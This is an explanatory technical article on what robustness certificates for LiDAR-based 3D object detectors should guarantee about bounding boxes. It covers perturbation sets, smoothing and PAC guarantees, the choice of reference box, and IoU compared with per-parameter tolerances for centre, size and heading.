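# What a Certified 3D Object Detector Should Guarantee About Its Bounding Boxes

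## What does a 3D detector output, and what is a certificate for it?

A 3D object detector is a program that finds objects in sensor data and puts a 3D box around each one. Self-driving cars use these detectors to locate other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and their planning software uses the boxes to choose a path. Many detectors use data from LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. These measurements produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud.

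Modern detectors are neural networks, and small, well-chosen changes to the input can make a neural network fail. Some researchers attack detectors to see how easily they fail. Others try to prove that a detector cannot fail under any change within a stated range, and such a proof is called a certificate. For a network that only names the object in its input, the proof should fairly obviously show that the name stays the same. A detector's output is more complicated, so it helps to follow one scan through the detector.

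### From a scan to a list of boxes

The 64-beam LiDAR behind the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings, returns about 180,000 points every tenth of a second. The 32-beam LiDAR behind nuScenes, another such collection, returns about 30,000 points per scan. Both figures come from *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020). Each point has three coordinates and a reflectance value, and the points have no particular order.

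*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a fast detector that researchers still use as a baseline. It divides the ground into squares 16 cm on a side and sorts the points into the vertical columns, or pillars, above them. About 97% of the pillars are empty. A small network condenses the points in each remaining pillar into 64 numbers and stores them at the pillar's position on the ground. The result resembles an overhead image with 64 colour channels, which an ordinary image network can process. That network starts from template boxes placed across the image. The car template is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and comes in two orientations at right angles. For each template, the network outputs class scores and corrections that shift, resize and rotate the template into a candidate box.

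CenterPoint, by Yin and colleagues, detects objects without templates. It computes an overhead heatmap for each class, takes the peaks as object centres, and predicts the size and heading at each peak. The height of the peak is the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the box is to hold an object.

Either design produces far more candidates than there are objects, because several neighbouring templates or peaks can fit the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. A score threshold removes low-scoring candidates.

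Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) note in *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* that the fixed thresholds in NMS can delete valid boxes or keep false ones in crowded scenes. When they filtered CenterPoint's candidates with a learned filter instead of the usual rule, the share of cars that the detector could find to within half a metre rose from 0.84 to 0.92, because the usual rule had been deleting good boxes. Some newer detectors learn during training to report each object once, and do not use NMS.

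What remains is a list, and its length depends on the threshold as well as on the street. In the pipeline of *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), raising the score threshold from 0.05 to 0.50 discarded six of every seven detections. Each entry in the list has a class, a confidence score and a box, and the box is seven numbers:

$$b = (x, y, z, l, w, h, \theta)$$

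The first three numbers give the centre, and the next three give the length, width and height. The last, θ, is the heading, which is the box's angle about the vertical axis. Heading wraps round at 360°, so 359° and 1° are two degrees apart. CenterPoint avoids the jump from 360° to 0° by predicting the sine and cosine of the angle.

The standard measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together:

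$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A \cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If the car template slides 40 cm forward, its IoU with the old position is 3.5/4.3, or about 0.81. If it slides 40 cm sideways, the IoU is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. Waymo's benchmark requires an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles, so it would accept the forward shift and reject the sideways one.

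### The general form of a certificate

A certificate needs a perturbation set, meaning all the changed inputs over which the guarantee must hold, and a specification, the condition that the output must meet. Write *x* for the scan, *S(x)* for the perturbation set, *g* for the detector and *φ* for the specification. The certificate then states:

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x): \quad g(x') \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

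The difficulty lies in the word "every". *S(x)* usually has infinitely many members, so nobody can run the detector on all of them.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives specifications of this kind for systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. Given a scene with a vehicle ahead, the system must always output a box for it with a confidence score above a threshold, usually 0.8. Separately, that box must always have at least a stated IoU with the true box. One could instead compare it with the clean box, which the detector outputs on the unchanged input, but this would change what the guarantee means.

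A certificate covers nothing outside *S(x)*, so the choice of set matters as much as the proof. Three families are common for point clouds.

**Small shifts of points.** The usual budget requires the ℓ2 norm of the shifts, which is the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes, to stay below some radius. With a radius of 10 cm, an attacker could move one point by 10 cm or a hundred points by 1 cm each. If the attacker shifts all 180,000 points of a Waymo scan equally, each can move about a quarter of a millimetre.

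**Added or deleted points.** Here the budget counts points, and a new point may go anywhere. Liu, Jia and Gong, in *PointGuard*, define the distance between a cloud *P* and its changed version *P′* as

$$d(P,P') = \max(|P|,|P'|) - |P \cap P'|$$

and let the set contain every cloud within a distance *r*. They show a point cloud of an aeroplane that a classifier labels "radio" after an attacker adds ten points. On the road, an attacker can do something similar by firing laser pulses at the sensor.

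**Rotation or displacement of an object.** A few parameters, such as an angle or a distance, describe the whole set. Huang and colleagues turn the vehicle ahead through a range of angles, or place it farther away. These changes are physically modest but very large when measured in ℓ2. Turning a 3.9 m car by 10° moves the middle of each bumper by 34 cm, and every other point on the car moves too. The correct box moves with the car, so a specification that required an unchanged output would be wrong.

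### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a deterministic proof, which holds without exception if the mathematics and the code are right. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof by computing a shape that encloses every transformed input, pushing that shape through the network layer by layer, and checking that every output in the final shape is acceptable. For a network that classifies single objects, the paper proves robustness to rotations of up to 60° in either direction on 95.7% of point clouds. The final shape is larger than the true set of outputs, so the method can fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust.

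Another approach is to design the classifier so that the proof is easy. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a hash function to split a cloud into many small clouds, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. An added or deleted point affects only one small cloud. Suppose 400 small clouds vote 301 to 99 for "car". A hundred added points can flip at most a hundred votes, which leaves 201 to 199, so the label is still "car". On a standard set of object models, the method's certified accuracy was 79% against an attacker who could change any 50 points.

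Detectors are large networks with complex outputs. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of robust detection, describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

Smoothing certificates work for larger networks but are slightly less certain. They apply to a smoothed detector, which runs the original detector on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. For boxes, it takes the median, a method that *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to certify object detectors against ℓ2-bounded changes. The bound covers every input in the perturbation set, but it is estimated from random samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Plain Gaussian smoothing also requires a fixed number of points, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it cannot cover added or deleted points.

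In *PointCert*, Zhang and colleagues consider an error probability of 0.001, or one wrong certificate in a thousand on average, insufficient for systems that classify point clouds all the time. At ten scans a second, that is an average of one wrong certificate per object every 100 seconds. A wrong certificate is much less serious than a wrong detection, because it means that a harmful change exists somewhere in the set, and someone would still have to find it and carry it out. Taking more samples also lowers the error probability at a given tightness of the bound. Probabilistic methods can certify many more point clouds than deterministic ones. In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) certified 83.8% of point clouds against twists of up to 20° either way, at 99.9% confidence, while the deterministic method of Lorenz and colleagues certified 20.3%.

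A PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", is weaker in kind. As *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) sets it out, the condition holds with confidence at least 1 − η for all but a fraction ε of the perturbations:

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{fraction of perturbations that violate } \varphi \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\eta$$

The simplest way to get one is to test randomly drawn perturbations. If 688 random draws all pass, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of perturbations break the detector. This works on any network, however large. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) similarly argues for giving up certainty for networks that label every pixel of an image, because deterministic methods are computationally intractable for them.

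Smoothing and PAC guarantees are easy to confuse because both come with a small probability of failure. With smoothing, that probability comes entirely from the sampling, and if the sample was representative, no perturbation in the set breaks the specification. A PAC guarantee leaves up to a fraction ε of the perturbations uncovered even when the sample was representative. That may be acceptable for sensor noise, which isn't chosen to cause failures, but an attacker will look for the perturbations that the random draws missed.

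### What testing by attack can show

An attack searches the perturbation set for a failure. If it finds one, the detector is not robust on that set, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four detectors, two older and two recent, and found the recent ones as vulnerable as the older ones. An attack that shifts points reduced CenterPoint's average precision (the usual benchmark score) for cars by 65.5% on nuScenes and 91.0% on Waymo. The same attack reduced PointPillars' score on nuScenes by only 10.0%, but an attack that adds points reduced it by 85.4%.

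The fifth attack was a black-box one, which needs no access to the network's internals. It typically caused drops below 2.6%, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but one weak attack is not enough to support that conclusion. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated black-box attacks on the sensor and tested nine detectors. An attack that erased nearly all laser returns from a 10° sector around a vehicle succeeded in 68% to 90% of cases, depending on the detector. This is a far larger change to the scan, and no certificate could guarantee that a detector will find a car from a single scan with no points on it. Still, the result shows that one attack's failure is little evidence that the next will fail. Attacks can only give an upper bound on a detector's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

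### Why boxes are harder to specify than labels

A certificate for a classifier can require that the label not change. If a certificate for a detector required the same of its boxes, almost any shift in the points would make it fail by moving some box a fraction of a millimetre, which is too little to matter. The specification therefore needs a tolerance, which somebody has to choose.

The attack studies disagree about what counts as failure. Chandorkar and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector gets the class wrong or its confidence falls below 0.15. In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues count a vehicle as hidden if no reported box reaches an IoU of 0.7 with the true one. A car reported with high confidence and an IoU of 0.65 therefore counts as detected under the first rule but hidden under the second. On nuScenes, Chandorkar and colleagues also found that heading was disproportionately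 sensitive to attack, even among objects that the detector still classified correctly. A guarantee of detection alone would still allow boxes with large heading errors.

Boxes can also appear or vanish. If the confidence threshold is 0.50, a box disappears when its score drops from 0.51 to 0.49. NMS can also make the reported box jump, even when none of the candidates move. If two overlapping candidates for one car score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change in the input can reverse their ranking, and the detector then reports the other box, which may be half a metre away.

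Detectors commonly sort their output by score, so two entries can trade places even if no box moves. A check that compared the lists entry by entry could then mistake this for a cyclist turning into a truck. Comparing the lists therefore requires first deciding which box in the new list corresponds to which box in the old one. If the lists have different lengths, some boxes will have no match.

Huang and colleagues avoid most of this by certifying detection of only one object, the vehicle ahead, and taking the highest-scoring vehicle box as the detector's output for it. This makes the mathematics manageable, but their specification does not limit extra boxes, so a detector that boxed the vehicle ahead correctly and also reported three cars that don't exist beside it would still pass.

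## What should the perturbed box be compared with?

A specification that limits how far a box may drift needs a reference box to measure from. This could be the clean box, which the detector predicts from the unperturbed input, or the true box that an annotator drew around the car. If the car moves, the reference box may have to move with it.

Researchers who study classifiers face a similar choice. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions of robustness by what they compare the perturbed prediction with: the prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the perturbed input. All three agree if the original prediction was correct and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Both conditions often hold in classification, but a predicted box is never exactly right, so for a detector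 the choice always makes some difference.

### The clean box

Comparing the perturbed box with the clean box requires no labels, so a car could in principle run the check while driving on unannotated streets. Smoothing would, however, require running the detector many times per scan. *Center Smoothing* (2021) certifies a face detector in this way. For a given amount of change to the image, it computes an upper limit on 1 − IoU between the perturbed and clean boxes. A limit of 0.2 means their IoU is at least 0.8.

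Comparing the perturbed box with the detector's clean box measures only stability, so a wrong box can be certified as easily as a right one. If a detector reliably draws a box that is half on a car and half on the hedge beside it, that box can be certified. So can a box around a car that doesn't exist. A car that the detector misses has no clean box, so it is left out of the statistics.

Diochnos and colleagues show that a rule can be very stable and still give wrong answers on inputs close to the original. They use rules that answer "yes" only if certain bits of the input are all 1. Suppose a learned rule checks 100 bits and the true rule checks only five. An attacker has to flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but never needs more than six flips to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong.

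### The true box

Most of the main work on certified detection compares the perturbed box with the true box. Chiang and colleagues call a box "certifiably correct" if its lowest possible IoU with the true box is above a threshold. Only this comparison uses the true box. The bounds on the perturbed box's coordinates come from the detector and its noisy inputs, so they would also work for comparing it with the clean box.

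In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) apply a method later named VerifIoU to a detector that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They count the detector as stable on an image if its highest-scoring box keeps a minimum IoU with the true runway box, 0.5 in their tests, under every perturbation in the set. They assume that the perturbations do not move the true box, which is safe for the noise and the changes in brightness and contrast that they study.

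*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) also compares the perturbed box with the true box, and it requires the right class as well. In one of its runway images, the clean box has an IoU of 0.89 with the true box, and a perturbation reduces this to 0.11.

A certificate of this kind proves that the box is correct to within the tolerance, which is what a user of the detector wants to know, but it is available only for labelled scenes. The share of test scenes that pass is a statistic about the detector and does not guarantee a correct box in a new scene.

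That share also mixes accuracy with robustness. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that if a classifier is wrong on the original input, a perturbation of zero already counts as adversarial. Similarly, a detector whose box is poor on the clean input fails without any perturbation. A certified score of 60% could therefore come from an inaccurate detector that is very stable or from an accurate one that is fragile.

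Brückner and colleagues separate robustness from accuracy by testing their SSD and YOLOv3 models (two well-known image detectors) only on images that the models already get right. For one brightness range, they certify 45 of 50 images with SSD. This result measures robustness alone. The share of all images that are both correct and certified must be lower than 90%, because the sample left out the detector's ordinary mistakes.

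### From the clean box to the true box

A simple inequality connects the two comparisons. Write

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \mathrm{IoU}(A,B)$$

This quantity, the Jaccard distance, obeys the triangle inequality: d(A,B) is never more than d(A,C) + d(C,B). Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, proves this for any way of measuring the size of a set, so it holds for box volumes at any heading. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, generalise a short proof that Gilbert published in 1972. For boxes, the proof goes as follows.

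Let *U* be the volume that *A*, *B* and *C* cover together, and let *A* △ *C* be the region that lies in exactly one of *A* and *C*. The distance d(A,C) is the volume of that region divided by the volume of *A* ∪ *C*. Dividing by the larger number *U* can only make it smaller, so

$$d(A,C) + d(C,B) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \triangle C) + \mathrm{vol}(C \triangle B)}{U}$$

For the remaining pair, dividing by *U* works in the other direction:

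$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A \cup B)} \;\le\; \frac{U - \mathrm{vol}(A \cap B)}{U}$$

We now compare the two numerators. Take any point that lies in at least one of the boxes but not in both *A* and *B*. If it is inside *C*, it is outside *A* or outside *B*. If it is outside *C*, it is inside *A* or inside *B*. Either way, it lies in *A* △ *C* or in *C* △ *B*. The first numerator is therefore at least as large as the second, and the inequality follows.

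Now let *b* be the clean box, *b′* the perturbed box and *t* the true box. In terms of IoU, the inequality becomes

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b',t) \;\ge\; \mathrm{IoU}(b',b) + \mathrm{IoU}(b,t) - 1$$

If the clean box has an IoU of 0.85 with the true box, and a certificate guarantees an IoU of at least 0.85 between the perturbed box and the clean box, then the perturbed box has an IoU of at least 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 with the true box. That just meets Waymo's requirement for vehicles. The bound drops quickly as the two IoUs decrease. Two IoUs of 0.80 give a bound of 0.60, two of 0.70 give 0.40, and two of 0.50 give no guarantee.

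This bound is the best possible without more information about the boxes. Suppose the clean box is 4 m long, the true box covers only its rear 3.4 m, and the perturbed box covers only its front 3.4 m. Both have an IoU of 0.85 with the clean box. They share 2.8 m of the 4 m they cover together, so their IoU with each other is exactly 0.70. The loss is a little smaller if all three boxes are the same size and are only shifted along one axis. In that case, two IoUs of 0.85 give 0.72, and two of 0.80 give 0.64.

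The inequality can also prove that a detector's error will persist under every perturbation in the set. If the clean box has an IoU of only 0.30 with the true box, and the certificate guarantees that every perturbed box has an IoU of at least 0.85 with the clean box, then no perturbed box can have an IoU above 0.45 with the true box.

On labelled scenes, comparing the perturbed box directly with the true box gives a bound at least as good as going through the clean box. The inequality is useful on the road, where the true box is unknown. It extends a certificate about the clean box to the true box, provided the clean box was accurate, and evidence for that has to come from labelled tests. If 90% of clean boxes reach 0.85 in testing, the guarantee of 0.70 applies to about 90% of boxes on similar streets, but nobody can tell from the certificate which ones.

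### When the object moves

So far the correct box has stayed where it was. Rotating the whole scan by 6° about the sensor, however, moves a car 20 m ahead about 2.1 m sideways. That is more than its 1.6 m width, and the old box no longer touches it.

Write *R*<sub>α</sub> for a turn by the angle α and *b(x)* for the box that the detector gives one car in the scan *x*. Turning a box moves its centre around the sensor and adds α to its heading, and leaves its size and height above the ground alone. Invariance means that the output stays the same:

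$$b(R_\alpha x) = b(x)$$

The correct specification is that the box moves with the object, a property called equivariance:

$$b(R_\alpha x) = R_\alpha\, b(x)$$

Invariance is right for the class label, length, width and height, because turning a car doesn't change them. It is wrong for the heading and the position of the centre.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, turn this into a general definition of robustness. One of their examples is a network that predicts trajectories from drone footage. When the drone rotates, the predicted paths should rotate too, even if the camera image is noisy. Their definition therefore combines a small perturbation with a motion, undoes the motion in the output, and only then compares. For a box with a minimum IoU of τ, it becomes

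$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(R_\alpha^{-1}\, b(R_\alpha x'),\; b(x)\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x) \text{ and every allowed } \alpha$$

Rotating two boxes together does not change their IoU, so we can instead rotate the reference box and leave the output as it is. The reference in this formula is the clean box *b(x)*, and replacing it with the true box *t* gives the version that certifies correctness. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that we usually can't compare an output with the true label of a perturbed input, because nobody has labelled that input. A known motion is an exception, since we can rotate the original label by the same angle.

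Schuchardt and colleagues prove that if a detector's boxes move exactly with the scan, an ordinary certificate against small shifts of points also covers every rotated copy of the scan. Common detectors lack this property. In PointPillars, for example, the grid and templates stay fixed when the scan rotates, so the boxes change in other ways besides rotating with it.

Smoothing can also destroy the property. Suppose three noisy copies of a scan put a car's centre at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), in metres from some fixed point. The median of each coordinate is 0. Rotating everything by 45° about that point moves the centres to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The medians are now 0 and 0.71, so the smoothed centre has moved 71 cm when it should have stayed still. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that coordinate-wise median smoothing preserves reordering and rescaling of the coordinates,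 but this does not extend to rotation. The method in *Center Smoothing* preserves rotation if it measures distance between boxes as 1 − IoU. It looks for the smallest ball, in the chosen distance, that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and reports its centre.

In COMMIT, Huang and colleagues use median smoothing to certify detectors directly against turning or displacement of the vehicle ahead. When a car turns on the spot, its true box should turn about its own centre while everything else in the scene stays put. The paper does not make clear that the true box turns with the car. The theorem that bounds the IoU uses a single true box, with no index for the angle or the distance. The algorithm divides the range into steps of 0.1° or 1 cm, bounds the IoU in each step and keeps the lowest value, but the true box has no step index there either.

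The rotation results don't show whether the true box moved with the vehicle, because a car of the PointPillars template's size that turns 30° on the spot still has an IoU of 0.56 with its old box, which passes the threshold of 0.5. In the displacement results, however, the vehicle's distance ranges from 10 m to 15 m. That 5 m difference is more than the length of a typical car, so a box that followed the vehicle would end up not overlapping a fixed true box at all. Since one detector still earned a certificate at the 0.5 threshold over the whole range in 48% of scenes, the true box almost certainly moved too.

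It may still have stayed fixed within each step, but this would hardly matter. A 3.9 m car that moves 1 cm forward keeps an IoU of 0.995 with its old box, and a turn of 0.1° lowers the IoU even less. By the triangle inequality, the certified IoU would be too high by at most about 0.005.

### When the right answer is unclear

A scan alone does not always determine which reference box is right. Suppose every point on a parked car shifts 2 m forward. If the car rolled forward, the right box moved with it, but if an attacker tampered with the sensor, the car and the right box are still where they were. The scans can be identical in both cases, and the detector must then give the same output.

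The two candidate references have an IoU of only 0.32. By the triangle inequality, they would need an IoU of at least 0.40 for any box to have an IoU of 0.7 with both, so no detector can meet both specifications. The specification therefore has to state what happened in the world as well as to the points. For shifts of about a centimetre, the choice of reference makes little difference because both readings give nearly the same box.

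Deleted points are harder to handle. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives the same answer before and after it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* similarly requires the true label to stay the same. For a point cloud, the natural reference would be a human annotator. If an attacker deletes all but three of a car's points, an annotator who sees only the scan will probably find no car, so this rule would exclude the perturbation from the set.

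This rule is fair to the detector, which could hardly do better than the annotator, but it is a poor one for driving. The car is still on the road, and the guarantee would exclude exactly the scans in which it is hidden. It seems better to keep the physical box as the reference and state a limit on the deletions, such as a minimum number of points that must remain on the car, so that readers of the certificate can see which cases it leaves out.

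The choice of reference matters even when the car stays partly visible. If the points on its rear half disappear, an annotator might draw a 2 m long box around the rest, and that box has an IoU of about 0.51 with the box of the full 3.9 m car. If the reference is the physical box, the detector has to infer the missing half from what it has learned about car sizes.

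## What do bounds on centre, size and heading guarantee, and what does a minimum IoU?

Given a reference box, a specification can set either a separate tolerance for each of the seven numbers that describe centre, size and heading, or a single minimum IoU. Published certificates for detectors mostly use IoU. The two options differ most on heading, which a minimum IoU limits only partly for cars and hardly at all for pedestrians.

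### The two specifications

Let *b* be the reference box and *b′* the perturbed box, with a prime on each of its seven numbers. For the centre, it makes sense to measure errors along and across the car, because 50 cm sideways puts a car in a different place relative to its lane and 50 cm forward usually doesn't. This means turning the displacement into the car's own axes:

$$\Delta_{\parallel} = (x'-x)\cos\theta + (y'-y)\sin\theta, \qquad \Delta_{\perp} = -(x'-x)\sin\theta + (y'-y)\cos\theta$$

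Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, use the same conversion when they train a detector to give steadier boxes. A tolerance specification then consists of seven conditions:

$$|\Delta_{\parallel}| \le \delta_{\parallel}, \quad |\Delta_{\perp}| \le \delta_{\perp}, \quad |z'-z| \le \delta_z$$

$$|l'-l| \le \delta_l, \quad |w'-w| \le \delta_w, \quad |h'-h| \le \delta_h, \quad d_{\circ}(\theta',\theta) \le \delta_\theta$$

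Certificates usually bound the centre's x and y errors along the sensor's axes, so finding the error along the car's length requires converting the bounds. If a car stands at 45° to those axes and the certificate allows 20 cm in each direction, the centre may be off by up to 28 cm along the car's length.

The last condition uses the circular difference between two headings. For headings between 0° and 360°, it is

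$$d_{\circ}(\theta',\theta) = \min\big(|\theta'-\theta|,\; 360^\circ-|\theta'-\theta|\big)$$

The heading error is at most 180°, for a box that faces backwards. *Argoverse 2* (2023), which describes another driving dataset, gives the formula as a plain difference between the two headings, so anyone who copies it has to add the wrap-around.

The IoU specification is a single condition:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b',b) \ge \tau$$

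### How far a box can move

Take a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. Suppose the perturbed box has the right size and heading but sits a distance *d* too far forward. The two boxes share 4.5 − *d* of length and together cover 4.5 + *d*. The width and height cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{4.5-d}{4.5+d}$$

At a threshold of 0.7, *d* can be at most 4.5 × 0.3/1.7, or 0.79 m. The same calculation gives 0.32 m sideways, using the width, and 0.26 m up or down, using the height. The largest allowed shift along any axis is (1 − τ)/(1 + τ) of the box's size along that axis, which is about 18% at a threshold of 0.7 and 33% at 0.5.

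A pedestrian's box is much smaller. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced the Waymo dataset, uses a pedestrian template of 0.9 by 0.86 by 1.71 m and a threshold of 0.5. This table gives the largest error of each kind when everything else about the box is right:

| Error | Car, IoU 0.7 | Car, IoU 0.5 | Pedestrian, IoU 0.7 | Pedestrian, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
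| Lengthwise | 0.79 m | 1.50 m | 0.16 m | 0.30 m |
| Sideways | 0.32 m | 0.60 m | 0.15 m | 0.29 m |
| Up or down | 0.26 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | 0.57 m |
| Heading, ignoring reversal | 16.5° | 35° | any | any |

If both boxes shift 0.9 m lengthwise, the car's box still has an IoU of 0.67 with its old position, but the pedestrian's box no longer overlaps its own.

These limits apply to one error at a time, and small errors add up quickly. If the box has the right size and heading, and *r* is the fraction of the car that it covers, the IoU is *r*/(2 − *r*). Suppose the car's box is off by 0.3 m lengthwise, 0.1 m sideways and 0.1 m vertically. Separately, these shifts would give IoUs of 0.875, 0.895 and 0.875. Together they give

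$$r = \frac{4.2}{4.5}\cdot\frac{1.7}{1.8}\cdot\frac{1.4}{1.5} = 0.823, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{0.823}{1.177} = 0.699$$

The box fails the 0.7 IoU threshold, although most people would call it a good box. Applying the same three shifts to the pedestrian's box lowers its IoU to 0.38, which fails even the looser threshold.

The vertical limit is the tightest of the three for a car, yet height above the road is probably the least useful coordinate to a car's planner. Vertical errors also make up a large part of the errors in practice. Waymo's 2019 baseline, a version of PointPillars, had an average precision of 80.1 for vehicles when the benchmark compared only the boxes' footprints on the ground, and 63.3 when it compared full 3D boxes. A detector could therefore fail a certificate based on 3D IoU mainly because of vertical errors, and a single IoU figure would not show this.

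### What a heading error does to IoU

If the car's box turns by 10° about its own centre, the IoU is still about 0.80. It falls to 0.70 at about 16.5° and to its minimum of 0.25 at 90°. It then rises to exactly 1 at 180°, because a box facing backwards fills the same space as one facing forwards.

Researchers disagree about whether IoU is too strict or too lenient on heading. *ToosiCubix* (2025), a study of how to label vehicles in camera images, lists insensitivity to orientation as a weakness of IoU. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025) complain in *Contour Errors* that even minor heading errors can push IoU below the threshold. Both criticisms can be right, because the effect depends on the object's shape. If the box around a 12 m by 2.5 m bus is turned by 10°, its IoU is only 0.66 and it fails. A pedestrian's box is almost square from above, so a heading error alone never lowers its IoU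 below 0.70. A box that has the pedestrian facing the road instead of along the pavement, a 90° error, still has an IoU of 0.91.

Reversed headings are common in some detectors. Cui, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models*, trained one detector with several ways of learning heading. One version learned only the line along which a vehicle points, so it could not tell front from back. It had the highest average precision of all the versions, 60.8 at an IoU of 0.7, but its average heading error was 59.9°. The error was only 1.7° when reversals were ignored, so about a third of its boxes must have faced backwards. A version that learned the full circle had an average heading error of 8.2° and a lower average precision, 57.1. Anyone choosing between these two by IoU alone would therefore pick the first, despite its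 reversed headings.

A third version, which also estimated the probability of a reversal, scored 60.7 with an average heading error of 9.6°, so accuracy and direction need not conflict. Most of the reversals were on stationary or nearly stationary vehicles. For moving vehicles, even the version that could not tell front from back had an average error of only 4.7°, presumably because the detector also received the previous half-second of scans. Parked cars are hard because their front and rear can look alike in a point cloud, especially at long range. Their direction still matters because it helps predict which way they will pull out.

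Benchmark designers have added heading to IoU in several ways. The simplest is to reject any box whose heading is more than 90° off, as *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) does, following the ONCE benchmark. *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2026) proposes multiplying the IoU by a weight that falls to zero at a chosen angle and applying the threshold to the product.

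Waymo keeps the IoU threshold but gives each accepted box less credit the larger its heading error. The paper's printed formula for "heading accuracy" is the circular difference divided by 180°, which is 0 for a perfect heading and 1 for a reversed one, so it must be measuring error. *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection with Multi-Stage Generalization* (2023) uses the same expression as an error. With the weighting, the baseline's score fell from 63.3 to 62.8 for vehicles and from 62.1 to 50.2 for pedestrians. If the weight is one minus the printed formula, these drops correspond to average heading errors of very roughly 1.4° for vehicles and 35° for pedestrians.

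### How benchmarks separate the errors

*nuScenes* (2019), the paper behind the other large dataset, avoids IoU for deciding whether a detector has found an object. A predicted box counts if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and the benchmark averages over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. For boxes within 2 m, it then measures three geometric errors separately:

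- The centre error is the distance between the centres on the ground, in metres.
- The size error is 1 − IoU after moving and turning the predicted box so that its centre and heading are right.
- The heading error is the circular difference, in radians.

The benchmark measures no heading error for traffic cones, because they have no front, and treats a half turn as no error for barriers. A tolerance specification would need similar exceptions. None of the three errors includes height above the ground, so a car's box could float a metre above the road without increasing any of them, though its 3D IoU would be 0.2.

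According to the paper, the designers avoided IoU because they wanted to separate finding an object from measuring its size and heading, and because a small position error can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero. In their comparison, IoU thresholds gave camera-based detectors scores of zero for pedestrians and bicycles, which made it impossible to rank the detectors on those classes. Researchers still use this protocol, for instance in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*.

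The winner of the 2019 nuScenes challenge had an average centre error of 0.30 m and an average heading error of about 22° over all classes. Detectors have improved since then, but errors like these are why a tolerance around the true box can't be as tight as would be ideal for a planner, since many boxes predicted from clean inputs would already fail it.

*Argoverse 2* also scores centre, size and heading separately. To calculate the size error, it divides the smaller value of each dimension by the larger, multiplies the three ratios and subtracts the product from 1. A box that is 5 m long and 1.6 m wide, too long and too narrow for our car, gets a size error of 0.20. The nuScenes formula gives 0.19, and we can't tell from either number which dimension is wrong.

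Wang and colleagues also separate the errors, but they do it to measure how much a detector's boxes jitter between two frames half a second apart. Comparing the two boxes directly would count the car's own motion as jitter, so they first express each box relative to the true box in its frame. They decided against then taking the IoU of the two boxes because they found that correcting one error could lower it. In their example, both boxes are 1 m wide and have the same height. One is 2 m long, and the other is 3 m long with its centre half a metre farther forward and 5 cm to the left. Turning the longer box 3° to the left swings its rear over more of the shorter one and raises the IoU from 0.61 to 0.63, so correcting the heading would lower the IoU again.

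One solution is to compute three separate IoUs, for centre, size and heading. In each, the predicted and ground-truth boxes differ only in that property. This converts metres and degrees to a common scale without letting the errors interact. The heading score is zero if the headings differ by 45° or more, because for some shapes IoU starts to rise again beyond that angle.

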